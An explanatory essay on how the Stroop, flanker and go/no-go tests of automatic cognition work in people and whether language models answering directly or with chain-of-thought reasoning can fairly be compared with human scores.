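# Is chain-of-thought prompting a fair comparison when language models take tests of automatic cognition?

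## What is automatic cognition, and how is it tested?

Automatic cognition is mental processing that happens quickly and without intention. For example, a literate adult who glances at a street sign reads it, whether or not they meant to. Psychologists have studied such processes since the nineteenth century, often with short, fast tests that measure how much a habit interferes with following an instruction. The best known is the Stroop task, in which people say the ink colour of a word that names a different colour.

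Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now take the same tests, and researchers compare their scores with people's. A model can answer at once or first write out several paragraphs of reasoning, called a chain of thought, and its score can change greatly between the two. Psychologists never had to deal with this complication when testing people. Whether the score with reasoning can fairly be compared with a human score depends on what the tests measure in people and on what a model does when it answers at once.

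### What makes a process automatic

The psychologist James Cattell suggested in 1886 that long practice makes word reading automatic. MacLeod, in *The Stroop Effect*, traces the concept to that suggestion and gives the usual criteria: automatic processes are unintentional, uncontrolled, unconscious and fast. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, adds efficiency to the list and defines each feature more exactly:

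- **Control.** A person controls a process when they have a goal about it, the desired state comes about, and the goal is what caused it. The goal may be to start the process, in which case the process is intentional, or to stop or change it. Reading a street sign can fail on both counts, since nobody decided to start and nobody can decide to stop.
- **Consciousness.** A person is conscious of a process when they are aware of its input, its output and the transition between them. If any of these is missing, the process is unconscious.
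- **Efficiency.** An efficient process needs little or no attentional capacity, so it still runs when the person is busy with something else.
- **Speed.** A fast process takes little time. This concerns the process and not the stimulus, since a brief flash can set off a slow train of thought.

Moors argues that these features do not always occur together, and reviews evidence against a perfect match between goals, attention and consciousness. Theorists also disagree about which features count. Some stress efficiency, some stress lack of control, and some require every feature. The forum essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relays an example from the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh, about the wrong answer that first comes to mind on a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. The answer is uncontrollable, because no experiment has found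 a way to make a different number come to mind first, but it is also intentional, because it comes only to somebody who is trying to solve the puzzle.

Automaticity also comes in degrees. MacLeod describes an experiment in which he and Kevin Dunbar trained people over several days to call white shapes by colour names, then showed them the shapes in conflicting colours (for example, the shape called "red" printed in blue). With practice, the shape names interfered more with naming the print colour, and the colour interfered less with naming the shape. At one point in training the two interfered with each other equally, although people were still slower to name the shapes than the colours. That result is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that interference occurs because the faster process finishes first. In another experiment, Dunbar and MacLeod turned words upside down, which made reading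 slower than colour naming, but the words still interfered as much as upright ones did.

Moors recommends specifying which features one means when calling a process automatic. For tests such as the Stroop task, these features are speed and lack of intention, and reading a familiar word is automatic in that sense.

### The habit and its suppression

The Stroop task, often described as a test of automatic cognition, also tests what psychologists call inhibition. On each difficult trial, an automatic process produces a response, and the person has to hold it back and give another. Ridderinkhof, Wylie and colleagues (2020), in *The arrow of time*, define inhibition as the suppression of strong habitual responses that are premature, out of place or in the way of a goal.

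A good result on a test of automatic cognition can come from a weak habit or from strong inhibition, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the result alone. MacLeod notes that people begin to show Stroop interference as soon as they can read. A child who cannot read yet would presumably name the ink colours without trouble, because there would be no reading habit to suppress. A very disciplined adult might do nearly as well by suppressing the habit.

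Three tasks come up again and again in this literature.

In the Stroop task, a person sees the word GREEN in red ink and has to name the ink color, red. This trial is incongruent because the habitual response, reading the word, conflicts with the required one. On a congruent trial, such as the word RED in red ink, the two responses agree.

In the **flanker task**, a person sees a row of five arrows, such as > > < > >, and presses a key for the direction of the middle one. In this example the correct key is "left", but the four outer arrows prompt "right". The row < < < < < is a congruent trial. Ridderinkhof and colleagues point out that even young children know at once which way an arrow points, so participants don't have to learn the habit in the laboratory.

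In the go/no-go task, letters appear one at a time. In the version that *A Hierarchical Model of Inhibitory Control* describes, participants press a key as fast as they can for Y or Z and do nothing for X. Each letter stays up for 750 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for one second. For example, an X might appear after a run of Ys and Zs, when the participant's finger is already moving toward the key. Three quarters of the trials call for a press, which creates a habit of pressing that participants didn't have before the task.

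The Implicit Association Test, which infers social bias from how quickly people sort words, also depends on timed responses.

### The interference score

Each of these tasks draws on many abilities besides inhibition. A person with poor eyesight or a slow hand will do badly on a flanker task even if the outer arrows don't distract them. Researchers therefore measure the difference in performance between congruent and incongruent trials. *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control* explains that congruent trials make minimal demands on attentional control and incongruent trials make strong ones, so the difference should isolate attentional control.

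The result is the interference score, which is performance on congruent trials minus performance on incongruent trials. In an invented example, a person does 100 trials of each kind and gets 98 of the congruent trials and 93 of the incongruent ones right. The interference score in accuracy is 98 − 93 = 5 percentage points. The same person takes an average of 620 milliseconds on congruent trials and 740 on incongruent ones. Because a longer time means worse performance, the subtraction is reversed for times, and the score is 740 − 620 = 120 milliseconds. In both units, a higher score means more interference.

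An interference score near zero can reflect either perfect inhibition or guessing. Somebody who guesses on every flanker trial gets about 50 per cent right in both conditions, so the difference between the two accuracies is about zero. Looking at the accuracies before the difference helps distinguish the two cases.

The go/no-go task has no congruent and incongruent trials in this sense. Its usual measure is the share of no-go trials on which the person presses anyway.

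### Why people have to hurry

For *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (1935), the psychologist John Ridley Stroop asked 100 students to name aloud the colours of solid squares and of words that spelled other colours. Half started with the squares and half with the words. He told them to go as quickly as possible and to correct all errors. They took an average of 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 squares and 110.3 seconds for 100 words, an increase of 74 per cent. On the words, 59 per cent of the students left some errors uncorrected, and those students averaged 2.6 in 200 responses. Nearly all of the interference was in the time they took, so an evaluator who looked only at final accuracy would have seen almost perfect performance.

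Most later work has done the same. Lee, Sellers and colleagues (2025), in *The forced-response method*, cite a survey in which 84 per cent of difference scores from such tasks used average response times. They criticise this measure because people can trade accuracy for speed, so a careful person and a hasty one with the same inhibition will get different scores. People who are slow in general also tend to show larger differences.

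The experimenters instead controlled how long people had to process the arrows. In an arrow flanker task, 126 participants watched a countdown to a signal and had to respond exactly when it came. The arrows appeared at an unpredictable moment in the last second of the countdown. With less than about 200 milliseconds to process them, people guessed, and accuracy was at chance on both congruent and incongruent trials. Between 236 and 415 milliseconds, people followed the outer arrows more often than the middle one on incongruent trials, so accuracy fell below chance. The gap between the conditions peaked at 44.9 percentage points, at 391 milliseconds. By 750 milliseconds it had narrowed to about 5 points, with accuracy at 96.4 per cent on congruent trials and 91.2 per cent on incongruent ones.

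The same people, doing the same task under the same instructions, had an interference score of roughly 0, 45 or 5 points, depending on differences of a few hundred milliseconds in how long they had to respond. Lee and colleagues suggest that if participants had ten seconds, accuracy in the two conditions would probably be nearly or entirely identical. They did not test this, but it is hard to imagine an adult getting the middle arrow wrong after looking at it for ten seconds.

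Ridderinkhof and colleagues favour the explanation that the outer arrows activate their response at once, while suppression of that response builds up gradually, so fast responses contain many errors and slow ones contain few. They report that in arrow flanker tasks the interference frequently reverses among the slowest responses, so that people do slightly better on incongruent trials. This supports active suppression, because if the activation simply faded, the interference could fall to zero but not reverse. The reversal is rare in the Stroop task, so the case for active suppression is weaker there.

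Under time pressure, people also fall back on habits they acquired only days before. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* summarises an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which one group practised matching four stimuli to four keys for 4,000 trials and another group for about 40. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the stimuli. When people had little time to respond, the heavily trained group pressed the old, now incorrect keys more often than the other group. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

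In go/no-go tasks, a fast pace and rare no-go trials help to create the habit of responding. In *Prepotent motor activity and inhibitory control demands*, Wessel compared fast versions in which no-go trials were rare with slow versions in which go and no-go trials were equally common. Brain activity related to inhibition was 75 per cent lower in the slow versions. People who take a slow, evenly balanced test therefore have much less to inhibit.

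*Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared a key-swapping task like Hardwick's with one in which an outcome loses its value and researchers check whether people keep responding for it. With more preparation time, habitual responses became less common in the first task but more common in the second. A short deadline is a good way to expose some habits, but researchers have to show that it works for each new task.

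Ordinary human scores also reflect more than automatic responses. People who respond when they feel ready, even if they are trying to be quick, have usually had time to override much of their automatic response. When Lee and colleagues let the same participants respond in their own time, only about 2 per cent of responses on incongruent trials came by 391 milliseconds, the point at which interference was greatest.

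### Fast and slow thinking

Many people will know this as the distinction between "System 1" and "System 2". According to dual-process theory, there are two types of thinking, one fast and effortless, the other slower and more effortful. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* says this view has been prominent in research on human thinking since the 1960s, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* brought it to a general audience. On this account, the word GREEN triggers System 1, and System 2 then supplies the name of the ink colour.

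The main criticism is that the features assigned to each type do not cluster together. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability occur together, and that psychologists should drop the division into two types. They were answering Pennycook and colleagues, including Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, who had argued that the theory never needed the features to occur together because a single defining feature is enough. In an earlier defence of the theory, Evans and Stanovich (2013) named autonomy as the defining feature of the fast type, whose processes run whenever their trigger appears and make few demands on working memory. Melnikoff and Bargh reply that a feature that correlates with no others cannot generate predictions. They also quote several passages in which the theory's defenders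 describe the fast type as quick and undemanding.

Melnikoff and Bargh seem to have the stronger argument, at least about how psychologists actually use the theory. But little in the tests depends on this dispute. The finding that habitual errors are common at 400 milliseconds and uncommon at 750 holds however many systems there are.

The terms "System 1" and "System 2" have no settled use for machines. This is one reason not to equate a model's immediate answer with human System 1 and its chain of thought with human System 2. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) calls language models in general System 2 machines because they produce text one piece at a time. By that usage, even a one-word reply comes from System 2. Roitman says explicitly that the terms are only an analogy.

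### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model runs it through the layers of its network once. This is a forward pass, and its result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. For a prompt $q$ and a reply of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, this gives

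$$P(abc \mid q) = P(a \mid q) \times P(b \mid q, a) \times P(c \mid q, a, b)$$

The probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The three tokens take three passes, and as Roitman notes, a reply of $T$ tokens takes $T$ passes.

Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. Each token the model writes becomes input to later passes, so writing gives it more steps and a place to keep intermediate results. The processing inside the network, which never appears in the text, is called latent computation. A one-word reply such as "red" depends on latent computation alone and takes a pass or two, while a reply with 300 words of reasoning takes perhaps 400 passes.

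Evaluators can get an answer out of a model in three ways.

A **direct answer** has no visible reasoning before it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model was asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model wrongly answered 27.

With **chain-of-thought prompting**, the evaluator has the model write intermediate steps before answering. Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, and later users often just tell the model to think step by step. On the apple problem, the model now wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models they tested. On problems that needed only a single step, it helped very little or lowered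 accuracy. For a person, a Stroop trial is about as close to a single step as a task can get. To test whether extra tokens were enough, Wei and colleagues also had models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same as with direct answers. The improvement in those models, now several generations old, therefore depended on the content of the steps rather than on extra passes alone.

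A **reasoning model** needs no such prompt, because its developers have trained it to produce a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Many reasoning models have a setting, called a reasoning budget, that limits how many tokens the chain of thought can use. Evaluators had to choose to add reasoning to older models, but reasoning models usually reason by default, so an evaluator who only pastes in the test items will unintentionally compare long deliberation with a person's quick key press.

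Stroop's students took about 1.1 seconds for each conflicting word, and people doing a flanker task usually need less. A model may write 300 words before it names a colour, which would take a person around two minutes to say at an ordinary pace. Lee and colleagues expect ten seconds to be enough to remove nearly all of the interference in people. This raises the question of whether a model should be allowed to write hundreds of words first when people have to answer in a second or less.

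One argument against allowing chain-of-thought prompting on these tests is that nobody would accept the score of a person who had spent two minutes on each trial. However, in the second a person normally takes, a habitual response can arise and be inhibited without any outward sign. It is not obvious that a model limited to one or two forward passes can do the same.

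## How do language models score on inhibition tests when they answer directly?

A model that answers directly can usually name the colour of one conflicting word, but its accuracy on a long list of such words may fall almost to zero. The score also depends on whether the model sees the colours in an image or reads a description of them.

### One word in an image

Vision-language models accept images, so they can take almost the same Stroop task as people do. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 of these models on 4,410 questions. Their work extends a conference paper by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Machine Psychophysics*. In the Stroop questions, the model sees a word such as "Purple" printed in orange and chooses the colour of the letters from two options. The researchers used 15 colours and varied the font,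 size, position and background.

The models averaged 96.8 per cent on congruent trials and 93.1 per cent on incongruent ones. The difference, an interference score of 3.7 percentage points, was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues describe the test as zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no worked examples. Some models may still have written a sentence or two before answering, so probably most, but not necessarily all, of the answers were direct.

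Some evidence suggests that this low score reflects a weak reading habit rather than strong inhibition. Of the 43 models that Wang and colleagues compared on both tasks, 37 were about as accurate at reading the words as at naming their colours. Interference was larger in photographs of objects with words across them, such as a tennis racket with the word "skateboard". Most models were better at reading these words than at recognising the objects. Accuracy in naming the object was 97.7 per cent when the word matched and 81.3 per cent when it did not.

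This fits the usual account of interference in people, in which the stronger habit interferes with the weaker one. It also means the small score on the colour task is poor evidence that the models suppressed anything.

### Up to forty words in an image

In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) tested what happens when one image contains many words. They posted a preprint in early 2025, and PNAS Nexus published the study in June 2026. The main experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models when the work began.

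*Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test in which each image contained between one and 40 items, and the model had to either read the words or name their colours. There were five kinds of list: congruent words, incongruent words, a mixture of the two, neutral words related to offices, and strings of the letter X.

The PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test* reports that, on fully incongruent lists, GPT-4o named 91 per cent of the colours correctly with five words, 57 per cent with ten and 15 per cent with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate on longer lists than GPT-4o did, but got only 24 per cent right with 40 words. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* gives the scores with 20 words as 22 per cent for GPT-4o and 76 per cent for Claude.

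Mixed lists were even harder. The press release puts accuracy on their mismatched words near zero, and heise's *Stroop effect* gives 0 per cent at 40 words. A blog post, *The Focus Failure* (2026), gives more exact figures of 1 per cent for GPT-4o at both 20 and 40 words, and 10 per cent for Claude at 40. Dolan reports these numbers as results for fully incongruent lists, but the journal gives 15 and 24 per cent for those, so Dolan has probably confused the two conditions.

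The other lists show that the models could do most of what the task required. According to the published abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, word reading was near-perfect and colour naming on congruent lists remained excellent at every length, though heise mentions some decline on the congruent lists at 40 words. Both models also named the colours of X strings almost perfectly.

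Accuracy near zero is too low for guessing, since guessing among four colours, for example, would give the right answer about a quarter of the time. Dolan reports that the models had gone back to reading the words, which would make every answer on mismatched items wrong. An earlier abstract, in Patel, Wang and Fan's *Supplementary Materials* (2025), described accuracy as falling "toward chance levels", which would suggest confusion more than habit. The later description fits the mixed-list results better.

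Headlines overstate how directly the models can be compared with people. TechRadar gives a human accuracy of about 95 per cent in tests lasting up to an hour, but that figure appears to come from earlier research, not from people who saw the same images. Still, Stroop's students managed 100 conflicting words in a row, so people should have little trouble with a list of 40.

### What a longer list adds

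Patel thinks this happens because the transformer, the type of network behind these models, has no dedicated mechanism for enforcing a goal. Its attention mechanism sets how much weight each part of the input gets. In Patel's view, the instruction to name colours can therefore reduce the influence of reading but not eliminate it, and models fall back on reading as the list grows. Patel also told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, and that the study does not show they are incapable of the task. Patel claims that such training would produce a skill specific to the task rather than general control.

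But with a longer list, the model also has to find more words in the image, keep its place among them and write a longer reply. Each answer depends on the earlier ones too, so the thirtieth colour depends on the image, the instruction and the 29 answers already in the reply. The reply contains no written reasoning, but its last answer is very different from the single response that most modern Stroop tasks collect on each trial.

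Accuracy did not drop on lists of 40 X strings, so difficulty finding and naming that many items in order does not explain the failure. The failure occurred only on lists that were long and contained conflicting items.

The X strings cannot rule out an effect of the model's own answers. Suppose GPT-4o is working through an incongruent list and reads the sixth word by mistake. Its reply now contains an example of reading, and language models tend to continue patterns they find in the text. A string of Xs has no colour word to read, so this kind of mistake cannot start or spread. GPT-4o's scores are at least compatible with this, because multiplying each accuracy by the length of the list gives a nearly constant number of correct answers:

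| Words in the list | Accuracy on incongruent lists | Correct answers per list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 57% | 5.7 |
| 20 | 22% | 4.4 |
| 40 | 15% | 6.0 |

GPT-4o got about five colours right however long the list was. It may have named the first few colours and then started reading the words instead, although errors scattered through the list would give the same averages. Accuracy at each position in the list would help to distinguish these explanations. Claude's number of correct answers instead fell from about 15 in lists of 20 (76 per cent) to about 10 in lists of 40 (24 per cent).

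The same idea could explain why mixed lists were worse. When the word RED appears in red, "red" is the correct answer whether the model is naming the color or reading the word. A reply with many such answers gives the model less evidence about which task it is doing.

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* reports that 12 of 13 models did better on a Stroop conflict trial, where the word disagrees with the colour, when it followed another conflict trial. The exception was the best model, which may have had no room to improve. People show the same effect, and psychologists take it as a sign that conflict makes them increase control. The result seems hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the models fail to increase control as interference rises. However, if the previous trial stays in the model's context, a correct answer to it is also an example of naming the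 colour instead of the word, so the improvement may not require anything like human control.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by showing all 40 words and asking for the colour of only one, say the thirtieth. High accuracy would suggest that giving a long sequence of answers causes the collapse, while low accuracy would suggest that the conflicting words in the image are enough to cause it. Without that test, the long lists are good evidence that these models lose track of an instruction over a long reply, but weaker evidence about how well they inhibit reading on a single trial.

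### Colours described in text

Many language models can't see images, so researchers often turn the Stroop task into text. In the largest such comparison, *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 54 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. Three were reasoning models, and the other 51 answered directly.

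Hou and colleagues used a colour label instead of coloured ink, and the models had to report the label and ignore the word. They gave the models trial sequences that people had seen in an earlier study, and compared the results with published data from 521 people. The table shows these results alongside those for single words in images.

| Participants | Version | Congruent | Incongruent | Interference score |
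|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Hou and colleagues' reference data | Coloured words | 97.6% | 92.5% | 5.1 points |
| 54 models, Hou and colleagues | Text with colour labels | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.1 points |
| 47 models, Wang and colleagues | Single coloured words in images | 96.8% | 93.1% | 3.7 points |

On incongruent trials, the models in the text version answered with the word itself 37.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for people. These answers made up more than four fifths of the models' errors. Every family of models showed more interference than people did, and the models' interference was still larger when Hou and colleagues left out the three reasoning models.

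The two studies used different models, and the text study included many very small ones, so the results don't show that text makes the task ten times harder than images do. Nobody has published a comparison of the same models on matched text and image versions, which an evaluator would need to measure the effect of the format.

The text version also removes much of what makes the Stroop task a test of automatic reading. A person looking at RED in blue ink has to report the colour they see while suppressing the word they read. In text, the model reads both. For example, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, tell the model in words what colour ink a word appears in and ask it to choose the ink colour from two options. A person taking that version would read two equally familiar colour names and pick the one the question asked for. They would probably find it easy, but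 Hou and colleagues did not test anybody on their text versions.

A model that answers "red" when the label is "blue" might have a strong habit of repeating the main word, or it might have misunderstood which word to report. Congruent trials can't reveal the misunderstanding because both words are the same, and Hou and colleagues point out that a model can pass those trials just by reading the word. Neutral trials would help, because a model that answers "table" when the word is TABLE and the label is blue has not understood the task.

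Removing the time limit also affects the comparison. The 5.1 points in the table don't include how much people slow down, which accounts for most of human Stroop interference. Lee and colleagues' flanker results suggest that a strict deadline could also have made the human figure much larger. A model's direct answer takes about the same number of forward passes on every trial, so there is no equivalent slowing to measure. The probability that the model assigns to the correct answer might be a closer counterpart to human slowing, since it can fall before the answer changes.

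Some text tests contain hardly any conflict. Kean and Boix-Adsera report that Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, with reasoning mode switched off, scored perfectly on a task that requires picking out the one digit of three that differs from the other two. In the printed example, the digits are 1, 0 and 0, and the options are 2 and 1, so the distracting zero is not a possible answer. A perfect score on items like this is not evidence of inhibition. The researchers also used their text Stroop task to check whether an intervention in the network had damaged abilities other than logic, and they do not claim a perfect score for it.

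### Flanker and go/no-go tasks

Hou and colleagues' flanker task uses arrows typed as text, and the model answers LEFT or RIGHT. Accuracy fell by 12.5 points from congruent to incongruent rows in the models and by 5.9 points in people, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable.

Only 18 of the 54 models did better than chance on the congruent rows, which a model can get right without finding the middle arrow. Most of the models seem to have had trouble turning typed arrows into a direction at all. Guessing would have kept their interference scores low, which could explain the apparent rough agreement with people. Researchers call the need to interpret the arrows an auxiliary demand, because the test requires it but is not meant to measure it.

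Among the 18 models that passed, interference was 31.9 points higher than in people. Choosing models by their congruent scores could inflate the difference between the conditions, so Hou and colleagues repeated the selection with separate trials and found a gap with people of about 34 or 35 points. The better estimate is therefore that models that can do the task show much more interference than people do.

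The results from Wang and colleagues' image version are less clear. In their breakdown by task, accuracy falls from 87.3 to 86.0 per cent when the symbols are letters and from 85.9 to 82.4 per cent when they are numbers. Elsewhere they put the average difference for flanker-style conflicts at over 40 points. Until they explain this discrepancy, their flanker results are weak evidence.

In the go/no-go task, the model sees a colour word and must answer PRESS for one colour and WITHHOLD otherwise. The models pressed wrongly on 25.4 per cent of no-go trials and people on 21.4 per cent, again not a reliable difference. None of the nine direct-answer models with 27 billion parameters or more made this error.

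The perfect scores of those nine models don't establish that they have better inhibition than people, because the text version lacks the fast pace that helps create a habit of pressing in people. The model can still see recent trials, so a run of PRESS answers might encourage another, as with the lists of colours. Apart from that, the model only has to apply a simple rule to one word, and a perfect score may just mean that it can.

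### Larger and newer models

In the Stroop task, Hou and colleagues found that the nine largest direct-answer models showed interference only 4.3 points above the human figure, compared with an average of 32 points for all 54 models. Three of the nine showed more interference than people. With so few models, the uncertainty is wide, from 3.1 points below the human figure to 14.2 above. A separate analysis across all the models found no reliable relation between size and interference. The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that large models come close to people on this text version of the task.

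Wang and colleagues also found less interference in larger models on their standard tasks. They made the tasks harder by putting two conflicts into each question. On this version of the Stroop task, the models averaged 59.1 per cent on congruent trials and 36.6 per cent on incongruent ones, where guessing would give 50. Across the harder tasks, small models guessed on both kinds of trial, while larger models scored above chance on congruent trials and below it on incongruent ones.

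People in Lee and colleagues' experiment showed the same progression as they got more time, so Wang and colleagues propose that a model's parameter count plays the role that processing time plays in people.

The resemblance is imperfect because Lee and colleagues gave the same people different amounts of time, but a large model and a small one are different systems that may have been trained quite differently. The largest models also never fully overcame the conflict on the harder tasks, whereas people do when they have enough time. Larger models still generally do more computation on each forward pass, so requiring direct answers from every model does not give them all the same amount of processing and is less uniform than a deadline in milliseconds.

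Patel and colleagues tested newer models with a smaller sample in September 2025. TechRadar reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar difficulties and showed only "slight" improvements over the earlier models. GPT-5 in Thinking mode could name the colours without errors by writing and running a program, but Patel regards this as avoiding the test.

None of these models is current at the end of 2026, and Hou and colleagues tested no closed models. Comparable direct-answer results for the leading models of late 2026 do not seem to exist yet. The collapse on long lists has therefore been shown only for models up to September 2025. Newer models could do considerably better without any change in the network's basic design, which is consistent with Patel's remark about training data.

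## How much does step-by-step reasoning improve inhibition scores?

Reasoning removes most of the interference on the flanker task. In one pair of models the interference score fell from 47 percentage points to 7, and in another from 28 to 1. Results on other tasks are mixed, and there is hardly any evidence on the Stroop task.

### A flanker task with letters

The flanker figures come from *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026), which uses letters instead of arrows. The model is given a row of 5 to 11 letters and must respond to the middle one, answering "A" for X or C and "L" for V or B. The row XXCXX is congruent because every letter maps to A. In BBCBB, the middle letter maps to A and the other four map to L. The prompt includes BBCBB as a solved example and an instruction to reply with a single letter.

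Six models that answered directly were nearly perfect on congruent rows but got only 40 to 60 per cent of incongruent rows right, compared with about 93 to 96 per cent for people. Even when a model answered correctly, it gave the correct answer a lower probability on incongruent rows than on congruent ones. The outer letters therefore affected some answers without making them wrong, much as they slow down people who still press the right key.

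The researchers then compared two models with and without reasoning. The last column gives the resulting interference scores.

| Model | Congruent | Incongruent | Interference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct answer | 94.4% | 47.1% | 47.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 97.7% | 91.0% | 6.7 points |
| Qwen 32B, direct answer | 91.7% | 63.8% | 27.9 points |
| Qwen 32B, with reasoning | 99.4% | 98.5% | 0.9 points |

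Accuracy on congruent rows also rose, by 3.3 points for Llama and 7.7 for Qwen, so some of the improvement on incongruent rows is probably unrelated to conflict. The interference score adjusts for this, and it still fell by 40.6 points for Llama and 27.0 for Qwen. With reasoning, Llama came close to human accuracy on incongruent rows and Qwen exceeded it.

Qwen's remaining 0.9-point gap is too small to interpret. The task had 960 combinations of row and prompt, so if half were incongruent, the gap amounts to about four answers. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of interference when both scores are near 100 per cent.

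In an earlier version of the study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) left out reasoning models and chain-of-thought prompts "for better parity with human studies". They argued that these tests prevent deliberate thinking in people by demanding fast reactions. Their practical reason was that they needed the model's probabilities at specific points in its answer. The 2026 version keeps the direct answers as the main result and treats reasoning as a separate question.

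### Extra training or extra reasoning?

The Llama comparison changes both the model's training and whether it reasons step by step. The reasoning version is a separate model, which DeepSeek made by training Llama further on text from its larger reasoning model, R1. That training could have made the model better at handling letters and positions even when it writes nothing before its answer. An evaluator could separate the two effects by running the DeepSeek version with an empty chain of thought and asking the ordinary Llama to think step by step. De Langis and colleagues report neither result, so the 40.6 points are the combined effect of training and reasoning.

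A cleaner design tests one model with and without reasoning, so that the weights are the same in both conditions. The Qwen comparison probably used this design, but the paper is inconsistent about which model was tested. The text on reasoning refers to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B "with and without reasoning enabled", but the table of flanker results lists "Qwen2-32B", and the methods section mentions only Qwen3-8B.

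Qwen3-32B is the most likely candidate because it has a setting that turns reasoning on and off, whereas the Qwen2 series had neither a 32B model nor such a setting. If so, the 27.0 points for Qwen are the best available estimate of the effect of reasoning alone on this task, although they come from a single model.

Even switching reasoning off may not separate the conditions completely. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which includes Qwen3-32B among its models, reports that models sometimes write out their reasoning anyway. If this happened in the flanker task, some of the supposedly direct answers came after written reasoning, and the true effect is probably larger than 27 points. Evaluators can check by counting the tokens before each answer.

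### Why writing might help

One possible explanation is that writing lets the model look up the middle letter instead of picking it out from among the distractors. In the row VVVCVVV, the middle letter is C, so the correct answer is A, but the six Vs all correspond to L.

To answer directly, the model has to work out which position is the middle, find the letter there and apply the rule, all without writing anything down. In a very simplified picture, each letter adds support for its own response in proportion to its attention weight. If each of the six Vs has weight $w$, the C needs a weight of more than $6w$ for its response to have the most support. In a row of $n$ letters it needs more than $(n-1)w$, which is $4w$ for five letters and $10w$ for eleven. Real networks have many layers and are far more complicated, but if this picture is roughly right, direct answers should become less accurate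 as the row gets longer.

A model that reasons could instead write the following:

1. The letters are 1 V, 2 V, 3 V, 4 C, 5 V, 6 V, 7 V.
2. There are seven letters, so the middle one is number 4.
3. Number 4 is C.
4. C means A.

In the third step, the model only has to find the number 4 in its own text and copy the letter next to it. In the fourth, it only has to apply the rule for C. The Vs are still in the prompt, but the model never has to weigh them against the C.

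Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on the flanker task. People take longer when the letters conflict, but the models' reasoning was equally long on congruent and incongruent rows. This fits the explanation, because numbering the letters of XXXCXXX takes as many steps as numbering those of VVVCVVV. However, a model that writes at length about everything would show the same pattern.

The actual reasoning was also much messier than these four steps. It usually ran to several hundred tokens and often to thousands, for a task that people do in 300 to 500 milliseconds. In one case it included the question of whether "the middle letter" might mean the third letter instead of the exact centre.

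Three experiments would help to test the explanation:

- **Number the letters in the prompt.** The model sees "1 V, 2 V, 3 V, 4 C" and so on, and answers directly. If it then does nearly as well as it does with reasoning, the numbering is probably responsible for most of the improvement.
- **Change the written reasoning.** The evaluator replaces "Number 4 is C" with "Number 4 is V" and lets the model finish. If it still answers A, it is not relying on that line.
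- **Use neutral letters.** In HHHCHHH, the outer letters have no response attached to them. Errors on these rows would show that the model has trouble finding the middle even when nothing conflicts with it.

The third experiment matters most for interpreting the scores. In the 2025 version, de Langis and colleagues acknowledged that models might have difficulty with the concept of the centre. As with the text Stroop task, congruent trials cannot reveal this problem. If this is the main difficulty, reasoning helps models find the centre, which is an auxiliary demand of the task, and the improvement may not count as better inhibition.

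### How much attention has to carry

There is also a mathematical argument that reasoning makes some problems easier for a network. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models fail at some tasks because their attention can pass on only a limited amount of information at once.

They imagine cutting the input in two at an arbitrary point. To produce an answer, the network can use everything after the cut. From before the cut, it can use only a summary of at most $a$ bits, which can't depend on what comes after the cut, and at most $b$ individual tokens that it looks up. A problem is easy if some fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of any length, and hard if the requirement grows with the length.

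For example, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros is hard in this sense. The summary must include something like a running count, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits for $n$ digits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 digits. Looking up a few individual digits does not remove the need for the count.

Schnabel and colleagues prove that with a chain of thought, $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ are enough for any problem that a computer can solve. In the proof, the network writes out the steps of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time. Each step depends on very little information, so attention never has to carry much at once. But the number of steps can be impractically large.

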